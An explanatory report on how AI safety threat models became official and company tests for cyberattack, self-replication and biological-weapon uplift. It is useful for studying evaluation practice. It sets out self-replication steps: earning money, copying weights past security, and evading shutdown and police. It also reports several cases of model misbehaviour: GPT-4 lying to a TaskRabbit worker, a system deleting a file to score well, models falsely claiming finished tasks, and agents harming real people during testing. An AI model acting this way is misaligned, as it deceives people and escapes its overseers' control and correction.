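# How AI safety threat models shape government and industry AI testing

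## How a risk scenario becomes a test

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and since 2023 several governments have done so too. The testers check, for example, whether a model can break into a computer network or help an untrained person make a biological weapon. They concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Many of the harms they look for had never happened when the testing began, so people had to imagine them first. Safety research organisations, which are non-profit, academic or independent groups that study severe risks from AI, did much of that work.

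A threat model describes who or what could cause harm with an AI system, by which steps, and which of the system's abilities each step requires. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from a risk scenario, which is a concrete case of a threat model with a specific attacker, target and time. For example, one threat model is that AI might let security experts build cyber weapons that only states could build before. A risk scenario for that model is an expert with a grudge using an AI system to write malware and attack a nuclear reactor.

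### A cyber example, from decision to result

Gekker and colleagues, who work at the evaluation firm Pattern Labs, use one example to explain most of their method. A decision maker has to choose whether to allow an AI system's release, and worries that the system might enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure.

Test designers first identify the decision that the test will inform, then define the danger. They establish who will read the results and whether the decision will depend on anything else. In the example, experts analyse the results before they decide on release, and the decision covers one jurisdiction for the coming year. Setting these limits first saves work because, for example, a state without nuclear plants needs no nuclear scenario.

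The next step is to define the scenario. The decision maker is concerned with every infrastructure sector, but only with insiders, meaning developers who already work for the operators. That choice largely determines which ability would make the difference and so should be tested. An insider can already program and knows the site, so a test of programming skill or of scouting a target from outside would reveal little about added danger. Insiders lack skill in carrying out attacks, so Gekker and colleagues settle on lateral movement, which means moving from a machine the attacker controls to more important machines on the same network while still being able to run malicious code. Their general advice is to look for abilities that remove a bottleneck, handle the hardest part of the work, or let an attacker operate at much larger scale.

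The ability then needs a capability threshold, a stated level at which a developer or authority requires stronger safeguards. In the example, the system reaches the threshold if, 10% of the time, it can write code that moves through the network and does damage, such as wiping a server. Testers can measure this against the specific security products that the state requires its infrastructure to run. Gekker and colleagues want everyone to agree on the threshold at the design stage, because a dispute about it does far more harm after the results are known.

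No derivation is given for the 10%, and the risk it represents depends on how many attempts the scenario allows. An attacker with ten independent tries at 10% each has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, while an insider who would be arrested after the first failure has only a 10% chance.

The running example stops at the threshold, but the paper's design advice suggests a task in which the model starts on one machine in a realistic copy of an operator's network, with ordinary security software running, and has to reach and wipe another. The result could be misleading if the model saw the puzzle in its training data. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that produced the correct contents of a file without opening it. A model may also find a shortcut. In an older experiment, a system whose score depended on matching a certain file deleted the file, submitted an empty answer and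 scored almost perfectly. Withholding internet access makes the test less realistic, since real attackers have it, but allowing it lets a model look up published solutions.

How testers should interpret a result depends on the scenario. A model that completes nine-tenths of an attack and then fails scores zero on a pass/fail test. That score is reasonable if the worry is a model acting alone, but misleading if a human insider could finish the attack, in which case testers should score each sub-task separately. Testers also need enough attempts. A model with a true success rate of 10% will fail twenty times in a row about 12% of the time, so twenty failures are not enough to conclude that a model is below a 10% threshold. It takes 29 straight failures to bring that chance under 5%.

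Failing a test of a dangerous ability is stronger evidence about a model than passing one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the researcher Righetti, who argues that a model is probably safe in that respect if it fails, but may still be harmless if it passes, because answering biology questions is a long way from helping a novice build a weapon. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), developers typically use such tests to argue that a model lacks the ability and therefore needs no safeguards against that misuse. This argument is only as strong as the testers' effort to draw out everything the model can do.

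Government testers use a similar method. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, described its approach in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* in October 2024. Its staff map pathways to harm, identify abilities that would remove a barrier for attackers, and aim to define in advance which results would cross the threshold. They also compare each model with earlier models or with people, choosing experts or novices to suit the scenario. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares cyber results with human skill levels. Models handled apprentice-level tasks in 2023, and in 2025 they began to complete tasks that typically require ten years' experience.

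In 2024 the institute said that fully matching thresholds to tests was a goal it had not yet reached, and conceded that it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out a model's full ability. The method is still not a settled standard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a field that lacks stable scientific consensus and whose safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management.

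### An early common source

Much of this approach already appeared in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023), published that May. The paper proposed that developers test general-purpose models for the ability to cause harm on a very large scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and base decisions about training, release and security on the results. The proposal came partly from the AI industry itself. Thirteen of the paper's 21 authors worked at companies whose own models would be tested (ten at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic). The other eight came from universities and from research groups such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Alignment Research Center.

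The authors listed nine dangerous capabilities and called the list non-exhaustive.

| Capability | What a model with it could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit software flaws, and avoid detection inside a network |
| Deception | Construct believable lies and keep track of what to hide |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shift people's beliefs and bring them to act as they otherwise would not |
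| Political strategy | Plan for influence in settings with many actors |
| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to weapons or help build new ones, including biological weapons |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans of many dependent steps and adapt them to obstacles |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, or speed up the people who do |
| Situational awareness | Tell whether it is in training, under test or in use |
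| Self-proliferation | Break out of its computer, earn money, rent computing power and run other AI systems |

Most of these capabilities would help a human attacker. Situational awareness matters mainly for a model that evades its overseers, and because a model might do this, Shevlane and colleagues distinguish two kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers draw out its full ability. A propensity evaluation, which they call an alignment evaluation, measures what the model tends to do when it is free to act otherwise, such as whether it resists shutdown or pursues goals that nobody gave it. As a rule of thumb, they propose that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if it is capable of causing extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developers' intentions. Releasing such a model would then require very strong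 evidence about its propensities.

That evidence is harder to get. A model's statement that it has no objection to being shut down is weak evidence of how it would behave with a real chance to prevent a shutdown. A model that recognises a test could also behave well only while it is being tested. In practice, tests of capability and propensity overlap. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber capability test in which staff gave AI agents internet access, to mirror the tools of a real attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond the limits of their task and acted against real people. The institute had set out to measure skill but also learned something about propensity. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring runs live.

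Shevlane and colleagues left out harms from models that do important jobs badly, as well as structural risks, which arise from how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces. Shah and colleagues left out much the same two groups in 2025, and the papers have three authors in common. These choices of scope matter as much as the list itself, because an agency that adopts the list also leaves out the same risks.

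The paper collected ideas already in circulation. Before it appeared, the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, now the independent organisation METR, had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation, and OpenAI had tested GPT-4's skill in cyber operations. Its acknowledgements include the participants of a February 2023 workshop on dangerous capability evaluations. A later document that resembles the paper may draw as much on that workshop as on the paper.

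### Who carries a scenario into an official test

Besides the research organisations, the cases involve developers and government testers. Developers build the models, run most of the tests and write the policies that determine how they act on the results. Twelve developers had published such policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Government testers are newer. The British institute has about 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express. Its American counterpart is based at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The AI Security Institute (2026) also describes an international network with ten members. The Indian Express reports in *UK given access to safety-test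 latest AI models, minister says* that the British testers get access to models before release under voluntary agreements. Each of these tests therefore requires the developer's consent.

Scenarios move between these groups by several routes, of which published papers are the most visible. They also move through money and access, since a developer or an agency can hire outsiders to run tests or buy tests from them. In November 2024, for example, the AI Security Institute offered a bounty for new evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Scenarios also move with people who change jobs. Jade Leung, who worked at OpenAI when she co-wrote the 2023 paper, had become the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer by May 2024, according to the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

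Researchers also advise governments. Before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Apollo Research urged the organisers to demonstrate significant risks at the event and show how evaluations could help with them. Yoshua Bengio, another co-author of the 2023 paper, chaired the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, and the British institute says the report's interim edition helped identify which risks were critical enough to test. Outside experts sometimes help draft the official texts as well.

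### Telling influence from coincidence

Four kinds of evidence can link a research group's scenario to an official test: shared wording, citations, people who moved between organizations, and tests that an agency or company took over.

Shared wording is the easiest sign of influence to find and to overrate. In October 2023 the UK government, in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), suggested that developers test for "dangerous capabilities", among them offensive cyber skills, deception and help with biological weapons, and for "propensities" to apply capabilities in ways that neither users nor developers want. Five months earlier Shevlane and colleagues had used the same two terms for nearly the same ideas. It looks likely that the government's terms came from theirs, but the government described its text as a consolidation of thinking from research institutes, universities,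 companies and civil society, any of which could have supplied the words. There was probably at least one other source, because the details differ. The government placed "autonomous replication and adaptation" under propensities, even though it defined the term as a set of capabilities, whereas Shevlane and colleagues wrote of "self-proliferation" and listed it as a capability.

A resemblance between a test and a published threat model doesn't prove that the researchers influenced the test. Two groups working independently on how software could do great damage will both come up with hacking. Officials may also adopt the fashionable name for a test they had already planned, in which case the researchers influenced only the name.

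A citation shows that a source was known, but it may be only a courtesy, so counting citations does not show which sources shaped a test. *ANCHOR* (2026), a study of whether AI agents will carry out harmful work for malicious users, credits Shevlane and colleagues with an evaluation framework for extreme risks. However, it bases its choice of scenarios on the definition of catastrophic risk in Anthropic's company policy.

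Staff moves show that an idea could have reached an agency, but not whether the new hire brought it or was hired because the agency already held it. Leung's appointment is consistent with either explanation.

A test adopted in full is the best evidence of the four, because a test contains arbitrary choices. Two teams might both decide to examine lateral movement, but they would be very unlikely to independently choose the same simulated network, the same scoring rule and the same 10%. But an agency that has already decided to test for hacking may adopt an outsider's task because it is ready to use. In that case, the borrowing explains the form of the test but not why the agency chose that risk.

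There are three main rival explanations for that choice. The first is that it follows existing national security concerns and expertise. Security agencies worried about hacking and about chemical and biological weapons long before language models existed, and the British institute openly says that it favours areas where government has national security expertise. This explains tests for weapons and cyberattack well, but it explains much less about tests for self-replicating or deceptive models, which had no obvious place in an intelligence agency's older work.

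Company interest may also influence which risks are tested. Developers can gain from tests of dangerous capabilities that their current models fail, since each failure supports a release. Tests of remote catastrophes may also be less damaging to them than scrutiny of the harms their products cause today. The British institute evidently sees the problem, since it lists freedom from conflicts of interest in choosing which risks to test as one advantage of outside testers.

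Governments may also be responding to actual incidents. In October 2026, British ministers announced changes to a cyber security bill to protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks, after a series of cases in which frontier models hacked organisations during testing, as Infosecurity Magazine reports in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The phrase was familiar from safety research, but the timing suggests that the incidents prompted the announcement. The same month, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that risks now emerge during development, before any release. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues had already recommended tests before and during training, and suggested that even a company's internal use of a model might call for them. Perhaps the incidents added urgency to an idea that came from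 researchers. We would need to know what British officials were planning before the 2026 incidents to judge how much each contributed.

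## Self-replication: from a 2023 model test to government documents

Safety researchers worried about self-replicating AI models before any government tested for self-replication. A self-replicating model copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without human help. Computer worms have spread between machines for decades, but they only follow their programs. The researchers feared a model that could earn money, rent computers and find new methods when the old ones stopped working.

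### The threat model

The scenario came mainly from researchers at ARC Evals, which later became METR. ARC Evals was then part of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. The team called the danger "autonomous replication and adaptation". *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato et al., 2023) defines this as the ability to acquire resources, create copies and adapt to new challenges in the wild.

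*Autonomous replication and adaptation*, a personal post by one member of the team, sets out the steps. The model makes money, perhaps by freelancing or cybercrime, and buys computing power, where it installs more copies of itself and keeps them working. When a website closes or a company changes its login checks, the model researches the problem and finds a way round it. It also hides well enough that police are unlikely to discover it, or secures itself against fairly serious attempts to shut it down.

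The author was worried about what a system beyond human control might do after copying itself, since copying does no great harm on its own. If it captured even a fraction of the cybercrime or outsourcing industry, it could command billions of dollars, and it could work on getting better at something like designing biological weapons.

The post also proposes a threshold for a model that starts in an unmonitored data centre with internet access, some money and a copy of its own weights, which are the numbers that store what it learned in training. The model meets the threshold if it can earn more than it spends, buy computing power with the surplus and set up replicas that have roughly the resources it started with. Those resources make it possible for the replicas to replicate too. If every copy can fund one more, ten rounds turn one copy into about a thousand. The threshold does not cover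 escape, because the model already has its weights and is unmonitored.

### What ARC tested in 2023

OpenAI let ARC test early versions of GPT-4 before releasing the model in March 2023, and described the test in its GPT-4 technical report. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether this system, starting with a cloud server and a small budget, could make money, set up copies of itself and become harder to stop. It also tested the system on parts of this problem, such as phishing a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server and hiding its traces.

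GPT-4 proved ineffective at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, but it did better at some individual steps. In the best-known example, it asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker helped. The model could deceive someone to get past one obstacle, but running a business and a fleet of servers would be much harder.

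The negative result was also seriously limited because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and never had the version released to the public. OpenAI acknowledged that the released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, both of which matter for replication. It said ARC would need to fine-tune and test that version before anyone could judge the risk reliably.

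Kinniment and colleagues then published a more systematic test. They built four simple agents by giving language models tools for taking actions, and one of the agents used a pre-release GPT-4. The agents attempted 12 tasks, including writing a new language-model agent, writing a script to start an agent again whenever its machine restarted, identifying new employees at a company, stealing a login by phishing, and modifying an open-source model to handle longer texts.

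The agents completed only the easiest tasks, but they made some progress on harder ones. Kinniment and colleagues thought that fine-tuning could make agents built on existing models substantially more competent. They also warned that their tests gave no good assurance about the next generation of models, for example those with 100 times the effective computing power, unless developers ran further tests during training.

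Some readers thought the agents' low scores reflected weak tools. One commenter on the announcement, *ARC Evals new report*, reported trying the new-employee task with a browser agent that anyone could sign up for. In about 20 minutes, it found the email addresses of two people who had joined a company in the past seven months, just outside the task's six-month limit. The commenter thought a moderately technical person could get public models to solve nearly all the tasks. The team replied that the report was meant to lay out a method for evaluating agents. That is a fair defence of the method, but it means the scores are poor evidence of what models could do, even in 2023.

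Publishing the tests also carried a risk. In *Managing risks of our own work*, ARC Evals acknowledged the argument that such research makes dangerous abilities easier to develop. It noted that the creator of Auto-GPT, an early autonomous agent, said a description of ARC's testing had inspired him.

### How "self-replicate" reached the White House

In July 2023, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* set out voluntary commitments by leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies promised to red-team their models, which means having people attack and probe them for dangerous behaviour, before major public releases. They would give significant attention to five areas:

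- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- cyber capabilities
- the effects of connecting models to tools and other systems, including physical ones
- the capacity of models to copy themselves or "self-replicate"
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

The White House text leaves out much of the original threat model. It does not mention earning money or resisting shutdown in connection with self-replication. It also sets no threshold and prescribes no test, so a company could meet this part of the commitment with almost any serious attempt to check whether its model could copy itself. The commitments covered only models more powerful than any already on the market.

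The document gives no source for the phrase, so the case for ARC's influence depends on timing and professional ties. According to METR, a public update on ARC's evaluations of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude appeared on 17 March 2023, four months before the commitments. Shevlane and colleagues published their list, which included "self-proliferation", in May. ARC's full report is a less likely source than either, because *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) dates the threat model's proposal to July 2023, the same month as the commitments.

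OpenAI and Anthropic had both worked with ARC and signed, so one of them may have suggested the item. An official could equally have read OpenAI's account of the GPT-4 test, or a researcher may have proposed it directly. The wording gives little indication of the source, because ARC wrote of autonomous replication and anyone who knew about computer worms could have chosen "self-replicate".

Even so, safety researchers were probably the original source. By July 2023 there had been no incident of an AI model running copies of itself across the internet that officials could have been responding to, and ordinary cyber testing would have fallen under a separate item on the same list. The signatories may have accepted the item out of company interest, since GPT-4 had just failed such a test and promising to repeat it demanded little of them, but that doesn't explain who thought of it.

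The link to ARC is firmer in Britain, where the government's October 2023 guidance used ARC's exact term, "autonomous replication and adaptation". Two groups would be unlikely to coin that phrase independently, so its use is good evidence that British officials knew ARC's threat model, directly or through someone else, within months of its publication.

### Britain builds its own test

The UK AI Security Institute later wrote a much larger set of tests, *RepliBench* (2025). Its staff adapted fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a failure and work backwards to everything that would have to happen first. They concluded that a model would need four abilities to self-replicate: obtaining its weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing itself on new computers, and keeping its access to those computers while evading human control. They divided these abilities into 20 evaluations,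 each a family of related tasks. The institute's announcement gives two totals for the individual tasks, 65 in the text and 86 in a caption.

The British version resembles the threshold in the ARC Evals post, but the two differ at the beginning and the end.

| Ability | *Autonomous replication and adaptation* | RepliBench |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | Assumed: the model starts with a copy | Copy weights to another server past security measures of varying strength |
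| Obtain money and computing power | Earn more than it spends, for example by freelancing or cybercrime | Open a cloud account; pass an identity check |
| Install copies | Install its weights and supporting software on new systems | Deploy a copy that can then deploy another |
| Survive | Become plausibly resilient to opposition | Build a system for controlling a network of machines |
| Adapt | Research and overcome new obstacles | No separate category |

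Both sets of tasks also include opening an account with Amazon's cloud service and setting up a bitcoin wallet, but these choices are so obvious that they are weak evidence of borrowing. The differences are more informative, because they suggest that the institute's staff worked through the scenario themselves and did not simply take over METR's test. METR now lists the institute as both a partner and a funder, so each may draw on the other's ideas.

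None of the seven models in the RepliBench study could perform every component of self-replication. The best one scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, or on nine counting only the hardest variants. These scores overstate how reliably the model succeeds, because they measure whether it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds 7% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Like the insider in the earlier cyber example, a model trying to steal weights might get only one attempt.

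Models were good at using cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency, and they had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. All of them failed the identity check, which required a fake identity card and a matching selfie. Some tried to draw the card from scratch with basic graphics software. The models also struggled to set up copies that would keep running reliably and to get model weights past more realistic defences.

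Some of the failures may have reflected unwillingness more than inability. The UK AI Security Institute saw some models claim to have finished tasks without taking any action, and others refuse after noticing that the environment was a simulation. Scores that include such runs could understate what a model would achieve if it attempted the tasks or had been trained not to refuse.

According to the AI Security Institute's trends report, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The institute still judged that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real-world conditions. Its tasks are simplified versions of the real actions, and a real attempt would require a model to complete several of them in sequence undetected. If a model had an independent 60% chance at each of four stages, it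 would complete all four only about 13% of the time. Actual success rates differed by stage, with models doing best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing themselves and keeping their access.

These figures measure what models can do when someone tells them to replicate. In the same report, the institute said there was no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

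### Higher scores, lower priority

While models were improving at these tasks, the leading companies were giving the scenario less weight in their safety policies. OpenAI had previously covered it under its Model Autonomy category, which the April version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split up. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, so OpenAI measures it for each covered release and requires safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. Autonomous replication and adaptation became a Research Category, which commits OpenAI to further study but sets no threshold that could delay a release.

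OpenAI explained that the threat model was not yet mature enough for a Tracked Category. To qualify, a risk needs a plausible route to severe harm, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm must also be measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Replication does not fit these criteria well because copying is only a means to later harm.

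OpenAI's definition also narrowed the category to replication that leads to severe harm "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". A model that spread by hacking could therefore fall under cybersecurity, which OpenAI still tracks. To that extent, the change moved part of the scenario to another test and left the less developed part, in which a model supports itself without serious hacking.

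Anthropic also reduced the role of autonomous replication in its safety policy. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the policy first made replication a trigger for a stricter level of safeguards. In 2024 the company reduced it to a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards, and in 2026 it removed replication from that level's capability thresholds.

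METR's own tests had become broader as well. In an early release of its evaluation resources, METR said that its tasks were not closely tied to particular threat models. They measured something more like the ability to do professional engineering and research without help, and this work contributed to the time horizons that METR now uses to compare models. A general measure is useful because a model that can work alone for days is relevant to many dangerous scenarios, but a high score does not show which of them has become feasible. METR said it wanted tasks with clearer links to specific threats.

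METR continued to work on the scenario, publishing a new account of "rogue replication" in 2024. It has since begun to study whether agents take actions that no human intended and whether people could detect and contain them. NIST's October 2026 advice to watch channels for copying model weights suggests that officials are still concerned about self-replication too.

### Would the copies survive outside the laboratory?

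A sceptic can accept the RepliBench scores and still doubt that they are strong evidence about the threat, because opening a bitcoin wallet in a simulation is much easier than hiding from cloud companies, banks and police for months. ARC Evals acknowledged in its post that testers cannot directly check in a laboratory whether a model would avoid shutdown or accumulate billions.

Its answer was to make assumptions that favour the model. Testers check whether the model can go from one copy to a few, and assume it could continue from there. It need only be plausibly resilient to opposition. Testers expose it to moderate changes in its surroundings, such as a service closing down, and give it generally favourable conditions wherever a real test would be unsafe or impractical. Such a test should give a warning too early, and the author wanted a worrying result to lead to closer investigation.

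UK AISI replies similarly, claiming only that a model that cannot perform all the components probably cannot replicate. This is an adequate reply to the sceptic while models keep failing, but it gets weaker as scores rise. It also depends on testers having thought of every route. The failed identity checks looked like a significant barrier because a model needs a bank account or a cloud account to pay for computers. A model that breaks into other people's computers needs neither, and the 2023 post had already mentioned this route.

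Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, tested that route end to end. Models from mid-2025 broke into a second machine and set up a working copy of a model there in at most 6% of the runs they did not refuse, while one from February 2026 did so in 81%. The low mid-2025 figures support the sceptic, since the best models were already passing more than 60% of the institute's component tasks by then, but the later jump shows that such reassurance can be short-lived. Air and colleagues told the models to replicate, however, and used easy targets with a single weakness and no layers of defence, so their results do not show how long the copies would last once people tried to remove them.

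## Biological and chemical weapons: testing whether models help novices

Governments worried about biological weapons long before AI copying itself became a concern. Countries began signing a treaty to ban them in 1972, and the United States expanded its biodefence programmes after letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001. The newer concern was that a chatbot might help people with no training make biological weapons.

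This threat model depends on a shortage of skill. Making a dangerous virus takes laboratory experience that few people have, and hardly any of those people want to cause a pandemic. Axios' *Another AI threat* (June 2023) described the fear that advances in genetic engineering, combined with AI, might allow individuals to carry out biological attacks that had seemed possible only for governments. A model that could explain each step and troubleshoot failed experiments would increase the number of people with both the skill and the motive.

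Testers try to measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a harmful task with a model than with the resources they already have. Novices already have search engines and libraries, so a model that only repeats a textbook provides little uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

### A classroom exercise and a company's experts

The New York Times article *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, by Dance, reports that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had warned lawmakers about synthetic biology for years. In 2023 his course turned to chatbots. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes how three groups of three or four non-scientists spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses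 and outlined how a person might obtain them, and their safeguards rarely blocked these answers.

This was weak evidence of uplift. No group worked without chatbots for comparison, and nobody tried anything in a laboratory. Soice and colleagues called it a qualitative classroom exercise and conceded that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. They still recommended that outside experts in catastrophic biological risk test large new models before public release. Esvelt and one other author were affiliated with SecureBio, a non-profit biosecurity group that later built one of the field's main tests.

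Anthropic reported in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours over six months probing its model. The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, though not often in most areas. Anthropic thought the help to an attacker was probably small at the time but growing, and could become a real danger within two to three years. It kept the details secret for safety, so outsiders could not check this judgement.

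*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023), given to a US Senate forum in December 2023, describes how the biosecurity consultancy tested models for Anthropic. The firm wrote several dozen questions covering every stage of a weapons programme and put each to the models at least ten times. Casagrande reported that the models often made mistakes but answered almost every question correctly at least sometimes. Versions that imitated the models of several months or a year earlier did much worse. He admitted that nobody had yet run a comparison large enough to show how much models add to ordinary research tools.

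These findings reached officials quickly. Anthropic said that it was briefing governments and had advocated for the White House commitments of July 2023, in which companies promised to test for biological and chemical risks. SecureBio advised NIST on its duties under the 2023 executive order on AI, which also covered such weapons. But governments had long been concerned about these weapons, and Anthropic itself called national security an area "that governments are naturally familiar with". Testers went on to ask a narrower question, whether a chatbot helps a novice more than the internet does, and the safety researchers' contribution is easier to see there.

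### Plans on paper

In January 2024, RAND, an American policy research organisation, published the first substantial comparison, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Fifteen groups of three people played attackers, each group planning a biological attack in one of four scenarios. All the groups had internet access, and some also had one of two chatbots. Experts scored the plans and thought none was likely to succeed. The study found no significant difference between groups with and without a chatbot. RAND concluded in its summary that existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

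That conclusion is broader than the experiment allows. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that the groups only wrote plans. He also noted that the researchers added a group with long experience of language models partway through, because other groups were struggling to get past the chatbots' safeguards. The added group scored almost twice as high as the corresponding groups, but its members were also good at reading technical literature. The researchers concluded that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

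The result could also easily have changed because the study had so few groups. Casagrande, whose firm had worked on the study, told the Senate forum a month before publication that groups with a model planned the operational side of an attack significantly better, though not the science. The final report found no significant advantage.

OpenAI ran a larger trial, described in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people at student level. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Each person completed five written tasks by Gryphon Scientific, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored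 0.25 points higher than those without it. OpenAI judged neither difference statistically significant.

The trial cannot show whether models help experts more than novices. The experts gained more than the students, but only the experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly.

Critics focused on the statistics. Comparing many outcomes will turn up some differences by chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effect, at least one will look significant about 64% of the time. OpenAI therefore applied a correction that demands stronger evidence from each comparison. Walsh reports that the results would have been significant without it. The correction was defensible, but in a safety test it makes a missed danger more likely in exchange for fewer false alarms. OpenAI warned against relying on significance alone and said that nobody yet knew how large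 an effect would matter.

In October 2024, MITRE (2024), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, still rated chatbots no better than a web search for some research purposes.

### Outscoring the virologists

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, covers laboratory methods and diagnosing problems in experiments. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. The test comes closer than a textbook quiz to measuring tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists usually learn from colleagues in the lab and seldom write down.

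The Virology Capabilities Test paper reported that virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions matched to their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. The scores alarmed people who had expected a lack of tacit knowledge to stop novices from making biological weapons, because a model that outscores specialists on troubleshooting seems able to give novices the help they would otherwise need from an experienced colleague.

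The two percentages are only roughly comparable. The human figure comes from experts who each answered only a selection of questions in their own field, while models face the whole set, a limitation of such tests that the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions about. Model scores may not be comparable with one another either. Of the full test's 279 questions, 172 require images, so Beam's developers ran their text-only model on the remaining 107.

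More importantly, experts write the questions and use their own vocabulary. A novice in the lab has to notice that something is wrong, describe it well enough to get a useful answer, and recognise a bad one.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such scores carry over to physical work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They had a list of goals and an inventory that included materials they did not need, but no teacher or protocols.

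The volunteers could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous questions switched off. Hong and colleagues chose these models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. These tasks and two supporting ones stand in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

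In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) finished the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. One more success in the group with models would have made the rates nearly equal, so the difference doesn't show that the models hurt performance.

The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate with the internet alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If about 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, this range corresponds to between one and about 13 successes among the 77 people with models. The result is therefore compatible with models seriously hindering novices or more than doubling their chances of success.

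The trial had so little power to tell these apart because the work proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them, which would have meant about 31 successes in the second group. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates that occurred, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

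Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices could do such a task with the internet, about 28 could do it with a language model, with a plausible range of 15 to 52. They put the probability of any benefit at about 85%.

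This estimate deserves less weight than the main result because Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after seeing how few people finished. Both intervals have an upper end of 2.62, but one is for the whole core sequence and the other is for a single typical task. Both count against the idea that a mid-2025 chatbot turned ordinary novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, but neither rules out a doubling.

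Other measurements suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the model group, 53 people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 42 in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. A larger share of the model group completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells and careful handling look like. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work.

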